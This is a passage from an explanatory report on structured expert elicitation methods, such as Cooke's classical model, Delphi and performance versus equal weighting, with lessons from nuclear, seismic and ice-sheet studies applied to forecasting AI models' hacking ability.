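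More questions help only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose an analyst asks an expert to predict a new model's scores on ten tests, and the model turns out to be much better than anyone expected. Even a well-calibrated expert could then be too low on all ten because of a single mistake.

Calleo simulated how related questions affect experts' scores. About 5% of perfectly calibrated experts should score below 0.05, but when the questions were strongly related, 14% did with ten questions and 68% did with 100. The error was larger with 100 questions because the formula counted each repetition of the same surprise as new evidence.

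Calleo's simplest correction replaces *N* in the formula with the number of independent questions that would carry as much information. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to 11 to 13 independent ones. If Ben's ten questions were equivalent to six independent ones, his calibration score would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.005, which is about 50 times higher but still poor. The correction can't fully solve the problem, because with only one set of true values, a surprise shared across questions looks the same as a bias shared across them. Choosing varied questions from the start is safer, but takes some care for AI hacking ability.

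### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

In the classical model, the experts agree beforehand on how the analyst will combine their judgments, but they don't have to agree with one another or with the final answer. Other methods use more discussion, and some aim for a single answer that the whole group accepts.

In Delphi, the oldest of these methods, experts answer separately, often anonymously, then see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They repeat this for several rounds, and their answers usually converge. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful expert to dominate.

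Early versions of Delphi asked experts only for single best guesses. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, object that a best guess gives no indication of uncertainty, which is what an analyst most needs when the experts don't know the answer. Later versions can ask for ranges or distributions, but repeated rounds can still make a group look more certain than it should be if people move towards the average only because it is the average.

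The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings the experts together with a facilitator. Williams and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The experts learn about probability and practise on a toy problem.
2. They declare their interests, their expertise and the evidence they are using.
3. Each expert privately gives a minimum and maximum, a median and the two quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the probability.
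4. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's numbers and shows them all to the group.
5. The group discusses the differences and agrees on one distribution.
6. The facilitator explains what that distribution implies, and the group adjusts it if necessary.

In step 5, experts using SHELF judge what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion and seeing all the evidence, so they don't have to abandon their own views. If they still can't agree, the group may end up with two distributions instead of one.

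*Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, which used the classical model to study treatment for obstetric fistula, says that committees and Delphi try to eliminate uncertainty by forcing agreement. That is a fair warning about group pressure, but it would be too harsh a criticism of SHELF, because a group can agree on a very wide distribution.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first investigate the question and make private estimates. They then see one another's answers and discuss the evidence, usually with a facilitator. Afterwards each expert makes another private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, with equal or performance-based weights.

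The discussion is especially useful when experts disagree because they have read the question differently. If one expert assumes that a model's safeguards are on and another assumes they are off, averaging their answers makes little sense. In IDEA, the experts can discover the difference before giving their final estimates. In the classical model, the analyst has to catch it earlier, and Hanea and Nane recommend testing the questions on one or two experts who won't take part in the elicitation.

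Discussion can also pull everyone towards a confident speaker's mistake, which makes their second estimates less independent than they look. Keeping those estimates private reduces the pressure to conform but can't undo the influence of what people have already heard.

Scoring is useful whichever method the analyst chooses. While planning a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease, Williams and colleagues gave seed questions to a SHELF group and to its individual members, so they could score the group's agreed distributions in the same way as each expert's own. An analyst could do the same with a panel on AI hacking ability to find out whether the discussion had improved its members' judgments or only made them more similar.

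## Does weighting experts by their scores beat treating them equally?

The main argument for performance weighting is that experts perform very differently. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 classical model studies that clients commissioned between 2006 and March 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Of the 320 experts, 227 had calibration scores below 0.05, and about half scored below 0.005. But in 25 of the studies (26 by another count), at least one expert scored above 0.05. Equal weighting gives such an expert no more influence than a colleague whose ranges keep missing the true answers.

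*Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2016) compared performance weighting, equal weighting and quantile averaging as ways to combine the experts' judgments in these studies. Performance weighting had the highest product of calibration and information scores in 26 studies, quantile averaging in four and equal weighting in three.

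That comparison favors performance weighting, because the same seed questions set the weights and tested them. Suppose ten people each guess 20 coin tosses. The best of them will probably get 13 or 14 right, so a team that follows only that person will look skilled on those tosses but get only about half of the next 20 right. Colson and Cooke report that performance weighting typically scored 3.4 times as high as equal weighting on the questions that set the weights, but 1.4 times as high on held-back questions.

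### The dispute over held-back questions

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that were not used to set the weights. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win in at least 9 of the 14 about 21% of the time.

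Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that this test is biased. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight, and the test then uses the new weights to predict the answer to the removed question.

Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the test holds out one of the tails, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. The test then compares that forecast with the held-out tail. Holding out any other toss likewise lowers the forecast probability of its result. The bias is real, but this example is extreme because the experts are equally good.

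Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of this by luck at 0.12%, but the correct figure is about 0.5%, and even that assumes the two halves of a study are independent. Performance weighting did better on both halves in nine studies, worse on both in two, and better on only one half in the other two. A result that favorable would occur by luck about 3% of the time.

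Lin and Cheng repeated Clemen's kind of test on more studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies in 2008, but none across 40 studies in 2009. Cooke's 2016 supplement reports that many of their 2008 scores don't match the published ones, which makes the results hard to interpret.

Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) tried every way of splitting each study's questions into a training set, used to set the experts' weights, and a test set. A study with ten questions has 1,022 such splits. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 45 of 62 studies. Colson and Cooke removed studies that were parts of one larger study with the same experts, as well as any that overlapped with their own data. Performance weighting still did better in 31 of the remaining 40.

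For their own 33 studies, Colson and Cooke put 80% of the questions in the training set, because smaller sets gave unstable weights. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies. Cooke's three-way comparison also produced the number 26, but it is a different test. The choice of 80% helped performance weighting somewhat, since it won 19 studies with 20% of the questions in the training set and 23 with all the sizes combined.

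Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the 80% test to 49 studies, and performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42. If the earlier results are unchanged, it did so in all 16 of the added studies.

| Test | Method | Wins for performance weighting | Chance of doing this well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | Leave out one question at a time | 9 of 14 | 21% |
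| Cooke, 2008 | Split in half | 20 of 26 | 0.5% |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 | 0.02% |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% training, 20% test | 26 of 33 | 0.1% |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80% training, 20% test | 42 of 49 | 0.00002% |

The tests share many studies, so they aren't five independent pieces of evidence. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the last two papers, but the data are public, so critics can rerun the tests.

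Performance weighting beat equal weighting because it gave narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, its average calibration score on held-back questions was 0.43, lower than equal weighting's 0.54. Its higher information scores made up for this, and in the 33-study data they were about twice those of equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues consider the loss of calibration modest and point out that doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range.

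In a study with ten seed questions, however, the test set contains only two, which is too few to detect much overconfidence. Colson and Cooke reply that this affects both methods equally. That is true, but when the calibration test is weak, the result depends more on the information score, where performance weighting has its advantage.

### The case for equal weights

Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund that star investors never seem to beat. (Cooke replied that an expert winemaker can blend grapes into an excellent wine, but nobody would improve it by mixing bottles.)

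A small calculation shows why a simple average is hard to beat. Suppose Eve and Finn make independent, unbiased estimates, with average squared errors of 1 for Eve and 2 for Finn. The simple average of their estimates has an expected squared error of 0.75. The best possible weights, two thirds for Eve and one third for Finn, reduce it to 0.67. If the analyst mistakes Finn for the better expert and reverses the weights, it rises to 1.00. Reversing the weights increases the error three times as much as the best weights reduce it, and this ratio is the same for any two experts whose average squared errors differ. The analyst therefore has to pick the better expert more than three quarters of the time to beat equal weighting.

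Economists have often found that a simple average of forecasts is about as accurate as an average weighted using past errors. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, recommends starting with equal weights and changing them only when there is good information about which forecasters are more accurate.

Cooke responds that the differences between real experts are too large to miss. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Calibration scores exaggerate differences, but a gap that large rarely arises by chance.

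Winkler and others have suggested that the differences may still be mostly noise, because an expert might be tired or get an unlucky set of questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers among its members, question by question, a thousand times. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if the differences were only noise.

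This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others across the seed questions. It doesn't refute the idea that equal weighting is just as good, though Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. Experts can really differ even if ten questions are too few to show who is best. The differences also might not last. An expert who was tired all morning would do consistently badly, but might do fine the next week.

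The weights can be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from different sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support performance weighting as a method but can't validate a particular set of weights.

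Performance weighting can also discard diversity of opinion. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, a recent study that used the classical model, two of the nine participants received 93% of the weight. The performance-weighted estimates of the risk of death were lower than the equal-weighted ones for every patient described. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), who reviewed more than 50 years of research in *Forecast combinations*, write that one reason to combine forecasts is to avoid the risk of choosing a single "best" one.

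Cooke replies that an expert with zero weight hasn't been rejected, because the remaining experts already capture what that person would add. Performance weighting scored 2.0 times as high as equal weighting in studies where one expert received all the weight, compared with 1.4 times in the others. The larger advantage may only mean that the method works best when a panel has one outstanding member.

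Equal weighting can also work well when most experts are poorly calibrated. In the World Health Organization's study of foodborne disease, only 4 of 72 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, but *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* reports that the panels' equal-weight averages were acceptably calibrated. Overconfident experts often put their narrow ranges in different places, so the average is wide enough to include the truth, though it may be too wide to be useful. Performance weighting gave narrower ranges, raising the average information score from 0.52 to 1.14, and only one of the 112 distinct panels then had a calibration score below 0.05.

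Bolger and Rowe argued that unequal weights are unlikely to help much, because it is hard to measure expertise in a subject reliably enough to base weights on it. Cooke objected in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had ignored the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered that only experiments could settle the matter.

The public data contradict the claim that weights are useless, but all the tests above use seed questions for both training and testing. They show that performance carries over from some seed questions to others, not that it carries over to the questions the client needs answered, whose true answers rarely become known.

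### Averaging distributions or quantiles?

Equal weighting can mean averaging the experts' distributions or averaging their quantiles, and confusing the two can do more harm than choosing the wrong weights. Averaging quantiles hid the disagreement between Anna and Cara in the earlier example, and it can produce a range that neither expert believes. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6.

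Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, show that averaging quantiles amounts to taking the harmonic mean of the experts' probability densities at matching quantiles. Small values dominate a harmonic mean. The harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.02, while their ordinary average is 0.5. Quantile averaging often produces ranges that are much too narrow, although it is easy to calculate and some researchers recommend it. In 18 of the 33 studies, its calibration score was below 0.05, and in nine it was below 0.001.

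The choice of weighting also affects best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distribution was 286, according to Resources. Performance weighting gave 230 and narrowed the 90% range from 1–4,769 to 60–350. Cooke's group chose this example as an illustration, so it probably favors performance weighting more than most examples do.

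Across 570 predictions in the 49 studies, the average of the experts' medians typically had an error 1.46 times as large as the median of their averaged distribution, and 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted median. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their distributions. Performance weighting reduced the typical error by only about another 12%, even though it was tested on the same questions used to set its weights.

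### Can the analyst skip the seed questions?

Good seed questions take a lot of work to write, so analysts have looked for other ways to find the best experts. In the few studies that asked experts to rate one another, the ratings were negatively correlated with performance. Weighting experts by how often other researchers cite them did about as well as equal weighting.

Seniority is no safer as a basis for weights. The two participants who dominated the hip-fracture study were its best calibrated, yet they were surgical residents, who are still in training. Weighting by rank would have reduced their influence, although one small panel proves little. Confidence can even be a sign of poor calibration. Among the 72 experts in the foodborne disease study, those who gave narrower ranges tended to be less well calibrated.

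Weighting looks more promising for yes-or-no forecasts. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) tested weights based on behaviour, such as how many distinct reasons people gave and how far they changed their estimates after discussion. The forecasts came from three datasets, covering world events and whether scientific findings would replicate. Most of the methods performed similarly, and most beat the simple average. However, the researchers had already noticed in one of these datasets that people who gave more reasons were more accurate, so weighting by number of reasons needs a test on new data.

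Hanea and colleagues also point out that the evidence for performance weighting comes from questions about quantities. Scoring people reliably on the probabilities of events takes many more seed questions. This is another reason to ask experts how many steps of a cyber range a model will complete, rather than whether it will finish.

### When to use each

Performance weighting is the better choice when the experts are estimating quantities, at least one of them is well calibrated, and the analyst has at least 15 or so varied seed questions that closely resemble the target questions. In the 33 studies, performance weighting typically scored 1.54 times as high as equal weighting on held-back questions when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, but only 1.14 times as high otherwise.

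Equal weighting is safer when there are few seed questions, when one surprise could decide most of them, or when the experts' scores are similar. It is also better when a range that is too narrow would do more harm than one that is too wide. The analyst should apply the weights, equal or not, to the experts' distributions rather than their quantiles.

In doubtful cases, Colson and Cooke suggest testing both methods on some of the panel's own seed questions and using equal weights if performance weights do worse. In one study of surgical procedures, performance weighting scored 0.61 and equal weighting scored 0.36 on the questions used to set the weights, but on held-back questions performance weighting scored less than half as much as equal weighting. An analyst ranking AI systems can also calculate the ranking with both methods. If the order is the same, the choice of weights affects only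 the stated uncertainty.

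## How has expert elicitation failed in other risk fields?

In elicitations in other risk fields, experts have misread the questions, understated their uncertainty and known too little about the subject. Good weights can't make up for these failures. Some of the best-documented cases come from nuclear safety, where analysts had to estimate the chances of accidents that had never happened.

### Error bounds that were too narrow

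In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely reactor accidents were and how much harm they would do. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the final report, WASH-1400, in October 1975. The analysts broke each possible accident into a chain of smaller failures and combined their probabilities, relying on expert judgment where they lacked data. According to the press release, a person living near a nuclear plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

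After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group led by Harold Lewis to review the study. The group couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that their error bounds were much too narrow. It blamed sparse data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once.

Common causes can make backup systems fail together much more often. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails to start one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million. But if 5% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood, both pumps fail about one time in 20,000, or 50 times as often.

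The NRC accepted the criticism in a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. It no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable, and it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, which Lewis thought was written to tell the public that reactors were safe. It still supported the method, and its staff could use the estimates to compare alternative designs if they took the criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

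The same distinction helps with ranking AI systems. If experts overestimate every model's success rate by 20 percentage points, their numbers are wrong but their ranking can still be right. The ranking becomes less accurate when the errors favor one model, for example because most of the panel has used only one company's products.

Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, WASH-1400 had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident, and this helped restore its reputation. WASH-1400 proved more useful for identifying possible failures than for estimating how often they would occur.

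The NRC's next big risk study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. Its first elicitation relied mainly on in-house experts and project staff, and peer reviewers strongly criticised it. For the second, the team collected about 1,000 probability distributions from about 40 experts at universities, consulting firms and national laboratories. According to *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems*, the team also trained the experts in judging probabilities, helped them break hard questions into easier ones, interviewed them individually and documented the results. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* adds that the new process made possible the comprehensive uncertainty analysis that WASH-1400 had lacked.

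Reviewers liked the second elicitation much better, but that doesn't show its experts were well calibrated. Severe accidents are so rare that nobody could check most of the answers. An AI panel should expect overconfidence even after training, because most experts have scored badly in classical model studies.

### One extreme expert

In the 1980s, two teams estimated the earthquake hazard at US nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The US Geological Survey had warned that an earthquake like the one that hit Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could happen elsewhere on the east coast. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds, studied most of the same ones. Both published their results in 1989.

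The two studies ranked the sites by hazard in roughly the same order, but Livermore's average estimates were consistently higher, according to a review by the National Research Council. The averages sometimes differed by orders of magnitude, while the medians were much closer.

In seismic hazard analysis, one expert can dominate an average because experts' probabilities can differ by factors of 100 or more. Suppose four experts put the annual chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 4,800, roughly 21 times the estimate that four of the five experts gave. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) warns that equal weighting can produce an answer that not even the extreme expert considers representative of the field.

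At Livermore, the main outlier was "attenuation expert 5", one of the specialists who estimated how shaking weakens with distance. This expert's model had its greatest effect at sites on rock. The US Department of Energy's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) recommended corrections calculated from Livermore's results without expert 5, who had by then changed the model.

The outlier only partly explains Livermore's revised estimates, which also reflected narrower ranges from other experts for how often earthquakes occur. A wide range can raise an average by itself. If an expert thinks the annual chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, the average is about 1 in 20,000, five times the value halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. So simply telling experts to give wider ranges, which might seem to be the lesson of WASH-1400, can make the average risk too high.

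Livermore's first investigation of the gap found technical causes, such as different models of ground motion, but these didn't explain why competent analysts with similar data had chosen such different inputs. Later work there traced the gap to the way the teams had questioned their experts. Once the researchers took this into account, the results differed only by small factors. The agreement is reassuring, but large earthquakes in the eastern US are too rare to test either study, so both could still be wrong.

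### Rules for handling outliers

The NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose members included Budnitz and colleagues, to write better procedures. The committee concluded that hazard studies differed mainly because of procedure, not earth science.

For the most contentious questions, it recommends a panel with a strong facilitator. The experts discuss the evidence face to face and must evaluate all the credible models instead of defending their own. Each expert gives a personal estimate, then estimates what the whole field would conclude if everyone had the same information. The facilitator tries to represent the whole field's uncertainty, and shows the experts how their answers affect the final result so they can correct mistakes. This is expensive, so the committee reserves it for the highest of four levels of study. At the other levels, one person or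 a small team reviews the evidence and consults experts informally.

In the committee's test workshops, experts still disagreed about which single ground-motion model was best. But when the facilitators asked them to spread weights across several models, they gave very similar weights. Asking only for favourites would have made the experts seem to disagree much more than they did.

The committee still prefers equal weights if the discussion has gone well. It makes an exception for an expert who can't support an outlying answer with data or reasoning. In one earlier study, an expert gave a probability of 100% to earthquakes of the highest possible intensity throughout the north-western US. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that view a fifth of the weight. If only one in a hundred specialists would agree with it, the committee suggests a weight of 1/100. In the five-expert example above,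 reducing the weight to 1/100 would change the average from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000.

This rule aims to represent what a field believes, which may be wrong. In May 2026, an expert who predicted that a model would score 100% on ExploitBench by September might have looked like an outlier, but would have been right. Scoring experts on questions with known answers lets a lone dissenter earn influence regardless of how popular their views are.

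An extreme expert distorts the average less when the answers are percentages. If four people predict that a model will complete 10% of attempts and a fifth predicts 100%, the average is 28%. That is misleading, but not 21 times too high, as in the earthquake example. An extreme answer can again distort the average that badly if the analyst asks for quantities with no upper limit, such as the cost of finding a flaw or the damage from an attack.

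### Deep disagreement and shared mistakes

Twenty-two experts attended workshops in Washington and near London in 2018 to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would raise sea levels. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) report the results in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, the study with the unstable weights mentioned in the last section.

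The experts disagreed about why ice loss in West Antarctica had recently sped up. Seven thought the cause was mostly natural variability, seven put more weight on external causes such as warming, and eight gave the two explanations equal weight. Averaging their answers would make the panel appear to agree that both explanations mattered equally, although 14 experts favored one over the other.

When experts disagree this much, the choice of weights can change the answer a lot. In a pilot with nine experts, equal weighting gave an average of 62 cm of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100 with 3°C of warming. Performance weighting, which used only two of the experts, gave 34 cm.

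In the main study, the highest-scoring combination also used only two experts. Bamber and colleagues instead kept all eight whose calibration scores were above 0.01, so that both workshops were well represented. This lowered the combined score from 0.49 to 0.48. For 5°C of warming, the eight experts' combined median was 51 cm by 2100, with a 90% range of 7 to 178 cm. An AI panel could make the same compromise to avoid relying on two people from the same company.

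The experts also judged whether extreme events would happen together. For example, they estimated how likely meltwater was to be far above expectations if far more Greenland ice than expected slid into the sea. If the two were independent, the chance of meltwater exceeding its 95% quantile would still be 5%. Including the links the experts expected raised the estimates by roughly 15%. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) used a more detailed model in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* and also found that such links make very large rises more likely.

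Estimates of long cyberattacks have the same problem. Suppose an expert thinks a new model is equally likely to be strong, completing each step of an attack 90% of the time, or weak, completing each step 50% of the time. Using the average of 70% for every step gives a 3% chance of finishing a ten-step attack. But a strong model would finish 35% of the time and a weak one almost never, so the correct answer is about 17%. The analyst should ask about the whole attack, or at least ask how success on one step changes the chances on the next.

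Dependence between experts is a separate problem, which the ice-sheet study didn't measure. If the experts' errors are equally large and the correlation between any two is *r*, averaging *n* experts leaves an error variance of

1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*

times that of a single expert. With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.525, so the panel is only about as good as two independent experts.

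Some correlation among experts is unavoidable because specialists read the same research. Bamber and colleagues think their panel's high estimates probably reflect recent studies, including work on whether tall ice cliffs could collapse rapidly. If that mechanism is unimportant, many of the experts will be wrong in the same direction. The American and European workshops broadly agreed, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because both groups knew the same literature.

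Budnitz and colleagues consider complete independence among experts virtually impossible. They recommend giving every expert all the evidence, so that the experts are at least equally dependent on one another. This makes equal weights fairer, but 20 experts who have read the same report are still not 20 separate sources. Panels on AI have this problem too, because most outside specialists learn about the strongest models from a handful of evaluations.

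### Experts answering outside their specialty

The World Health Organization's foodborne disease study asked experts to judge how much different sources contributed to disease worldwide. Only 6% of the experts had calibration scores above 0.05, compared with 29% in the 33 commissioned studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed.

A low score can mean that an expert is bad at judging uncertainty or that the seed questions were outside the expert's specialty, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Some mismatch between questions and specialties is hard to avoid in a study of many diseases in many regions, because someone who knows one disease well in Europe may know little about another in Africa.

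Performance weighting can't correct for seed questions that test the wrong knowledge. An expert could earn a high weight by knowing general health statistics and still be a poor judge of how a particular disease spreads.

Computer security specialists also differ in what they know. A person who writes browser exploits may have no experience of attacking industrial networks, so one weight for both subjects could mislead. Separate weights would be fairer but would need more seed questions. Dividing 20 seed questions among discovery, exploitation and network attacks leaves six or seven for each, less than half the 15 that Hanea and Nane recommend.

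### Experts who were out of date about AI

For a 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and experienced forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the specialists expected this after 2030. Tests then showed that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done it.

This mistake affects the study's other results. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had already done so, but 1.5% may not be the experts' current estimate, because they might have chosen it while imagining that only a much more advanced AI could pass the test. Some might raise their estimate of the risk on learning that an existing model had passed, while others might decide that the test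 was less meaningful than they had thought.

This failure applies to AI hacking too. AISI, whose staff test these models for a living, expected its Zero Energy range to stay difficult for longer than it did. Specialists who don't follow AI closely are likely to be further behind. The simplest remedy is to show the panel the latest results before asking for estimates, and to date every answer. The analyst should ask a conditional question again once its condition has come true.

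### Anchors, unclear words and interests

Granger Morgan's 2014 review of expert elicitation covers several problems that arise in almost every field, including anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen or thought of and adjust it too little. An expert who first chooses a best guess may then give too narrow a range around it. Morgan therefore recommends first asking for the highest and lowest plausible values, then having the expert imagine how the truth could fall outside them.

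Showing experts the latest test results can also anchor their estimates. Those who have just read that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts may set their estimate of its successor's success rate too close to 30%. They still need the results, but the analyst can reduce anchoring by presenting results from several models and tests.

Experts also mean different things by words such as "likely". Morgan describes an exercise in which members of an advisory board to the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to such words. The lowest probability that counted as "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude between members, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". Readers could interpret the NCSC's "perhaps likely", mentioned earlier, in similarly different ways.

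Numbers don't help if experts misunderstand what they are estimating. The ice-sheet researchers had to discard the answers of two of their 22 experts, even though the group had discussed the questions beforehand. One had interpreted the physical processes differently from the questionnaire, and the other had misread the baseline. Budnitz and colleagues report that misreadings also caused much of the apparent disagreement in European tests of risk analysis. They have caused problems for panels on AI hacking too.

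Experts with a stake in the result are harder to deal with, because the people who know most about a model often work for the company that built it. Budnitz and colleagues' division of roles is a sensible compromise, in which employees can present evidence and argue for their interpretation while people with less at stake make the estimates. The committee also advises agreeing in advance on grounds for removing a panel member. In an earthquake study for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, these included promoting one theory and excluding all others, repeatedly failing to prepare, and being hostile to colleagues. These grounds concern conduct, which makes it harder to remove someone just for giving an unwelcome answer.

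### What is different about AI hacking

Analysts who study AI hacking can often check a prediction about a new model within weeks, so overconfident experts can learn from their mistakes and analysts can find out which experts to trust. This is a large advantage over those who study earthquakes or ice sheets. The ice-sheet experts' main estimates, for example, are for 2100 and later.

But an expert's record may also go out of date faster in AI than in geology. The processes that cause earthquakes barely change during a geologist's career, whereas someone who judged the models of 2025 well may misjudge those of 2026, so recent predictions should count for more than old ones.

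Ranking models by capability also avoids the hardest part of the nuclear studies, estimating the absolute probability of a disaster. Experts can judge which of two models is better at writing exploits without knowing how likely either is to cause a catastrophe. That advantage disappears if experts are asked how much harm a model will do, because the answer again depends on rare events and on failures that may share a cause.

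## Which seed questions would test judges of AI hacking ability?

A seed question is useful only if the experts who do well on it also tend to do well on the questions that matter to the analyst. So it has to come from the experts' field and resemble those questions. It also needs an answer that the analyst can check, that the experts don't yet know, and that arrives before the panel's other estimates go out of date, which for AI hacking means within weeks or a few months.

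These requirements often conflict. In May 2026, "How many of ExploitBench's 41 flaws will the best model fully exploit by September?" would have been an excellent seed question. Once OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's perfect score, the answer was easy to check, but everyone knew it. The owner of a private test can keep the answers secret for longer, but the experts have to trust the owner to report them correctly.

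### Why general knowledge won't do

Seed questions about general knowledge, such as the populations of countries, are much easier to write than questions about AI hacking, but they may not show which experts judge best in their own field. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs (1988), in *Calibration and Information in Expert Resolution*, compared experienced and inexperienced experts on both general questions and questions from their field. Performance on the general questions did not predict performance on the field questions. The two groups did about equally well on the general questions, but the experienced experts did much better on the field questions.

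Questions about AI models' release dates, prices or mathematics scores are poor seeds because answering them takes no understanding of exploits. Some security questions are poor seeds too. For example, the number of vulnerabilities published next month is easy to check, but it depends heavily on how much people search for them.

### How security experts have done

Researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm began using Cooke's classical model on security questions well before AI could hack. In *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) combined experts' estimates of how often attackers manage to run their own code on a target machine in 24 scenarios with different defences. The expected success rate ranged from 15% to 67% for attacks on servers and from 43% to 67% for client machines.

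In another study, Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt used the method to estimate how long a penetration tester would need to find a serious unknown flaw. The estimated chance of finding one within two weeks was at least 50% in all 16 types of project. The largest panel had 165 experts, who judged how well intrusion detection systems notice attacks. *Quantifying the Effectivenness of Intrusion Detection Systems in Operation through Domain Experts* (Sommestad, Holm and colleagues, 2014) weighted the experts' judgments by their performance on test questions. In the weighted results, having a system at all mattered most, followed by tuning it to its environment.

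These studies show that analysts can score large groups of security specialists, but the researchers turned to experts where measurements were lacking, so the studies don't show that the combined estimates were right.

In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues asked fifteen experts at a cyber defence exercise to judge how three factors would affect an attacker's chances, and checked their answers against attacks carried out during the exercise. The estimates were fairly inaccurate, though weighting them by expertise probably helped. The sample was small and came from a single exercise. The researchers also limit their conclusion to questions this abstract, so experts might do better on a question about a particular flaw on a particular machine.

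In a later experiment, Holm and Sommestad (2017, *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*) made 1,223 attempts to break into machines with ready-made exploits chosen from the results of an automatic scan. Only eight (0.7%) succeeded, all with the same exploit. The experiment imitated novices who can't adapt an attack to its target, so it doesn't refute the experts' 15–67%. An expert who answered "30%" to "How often do exploits succeed?" could be about right or more than 40 times too high, depending on which attackers the question meant.

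Holm, Sommestad and colleagues note in *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks* that experiments need many security experts in many scenarios. Measurements like these used to be rare for that reason, but AI models make them much cheaper. Once a range exists, ten runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy would come to about $1,700 and need no human attackers.

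Choosing experts who look well qualified is probably not an adequate substitute for seed questions. In *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues (2013) studied 271 people across four security surveys and found no significant correlation between calibration and either experience or self-rated knowledge. Agreement with the other experts was a better indicator, with an average correlation of 0.41, but that accounts for only about 17% of the variation in calibration. Agreement also doesn't help when a whole field makes the same mistake, as most specialists did about AI and virology.

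### Panels of language models

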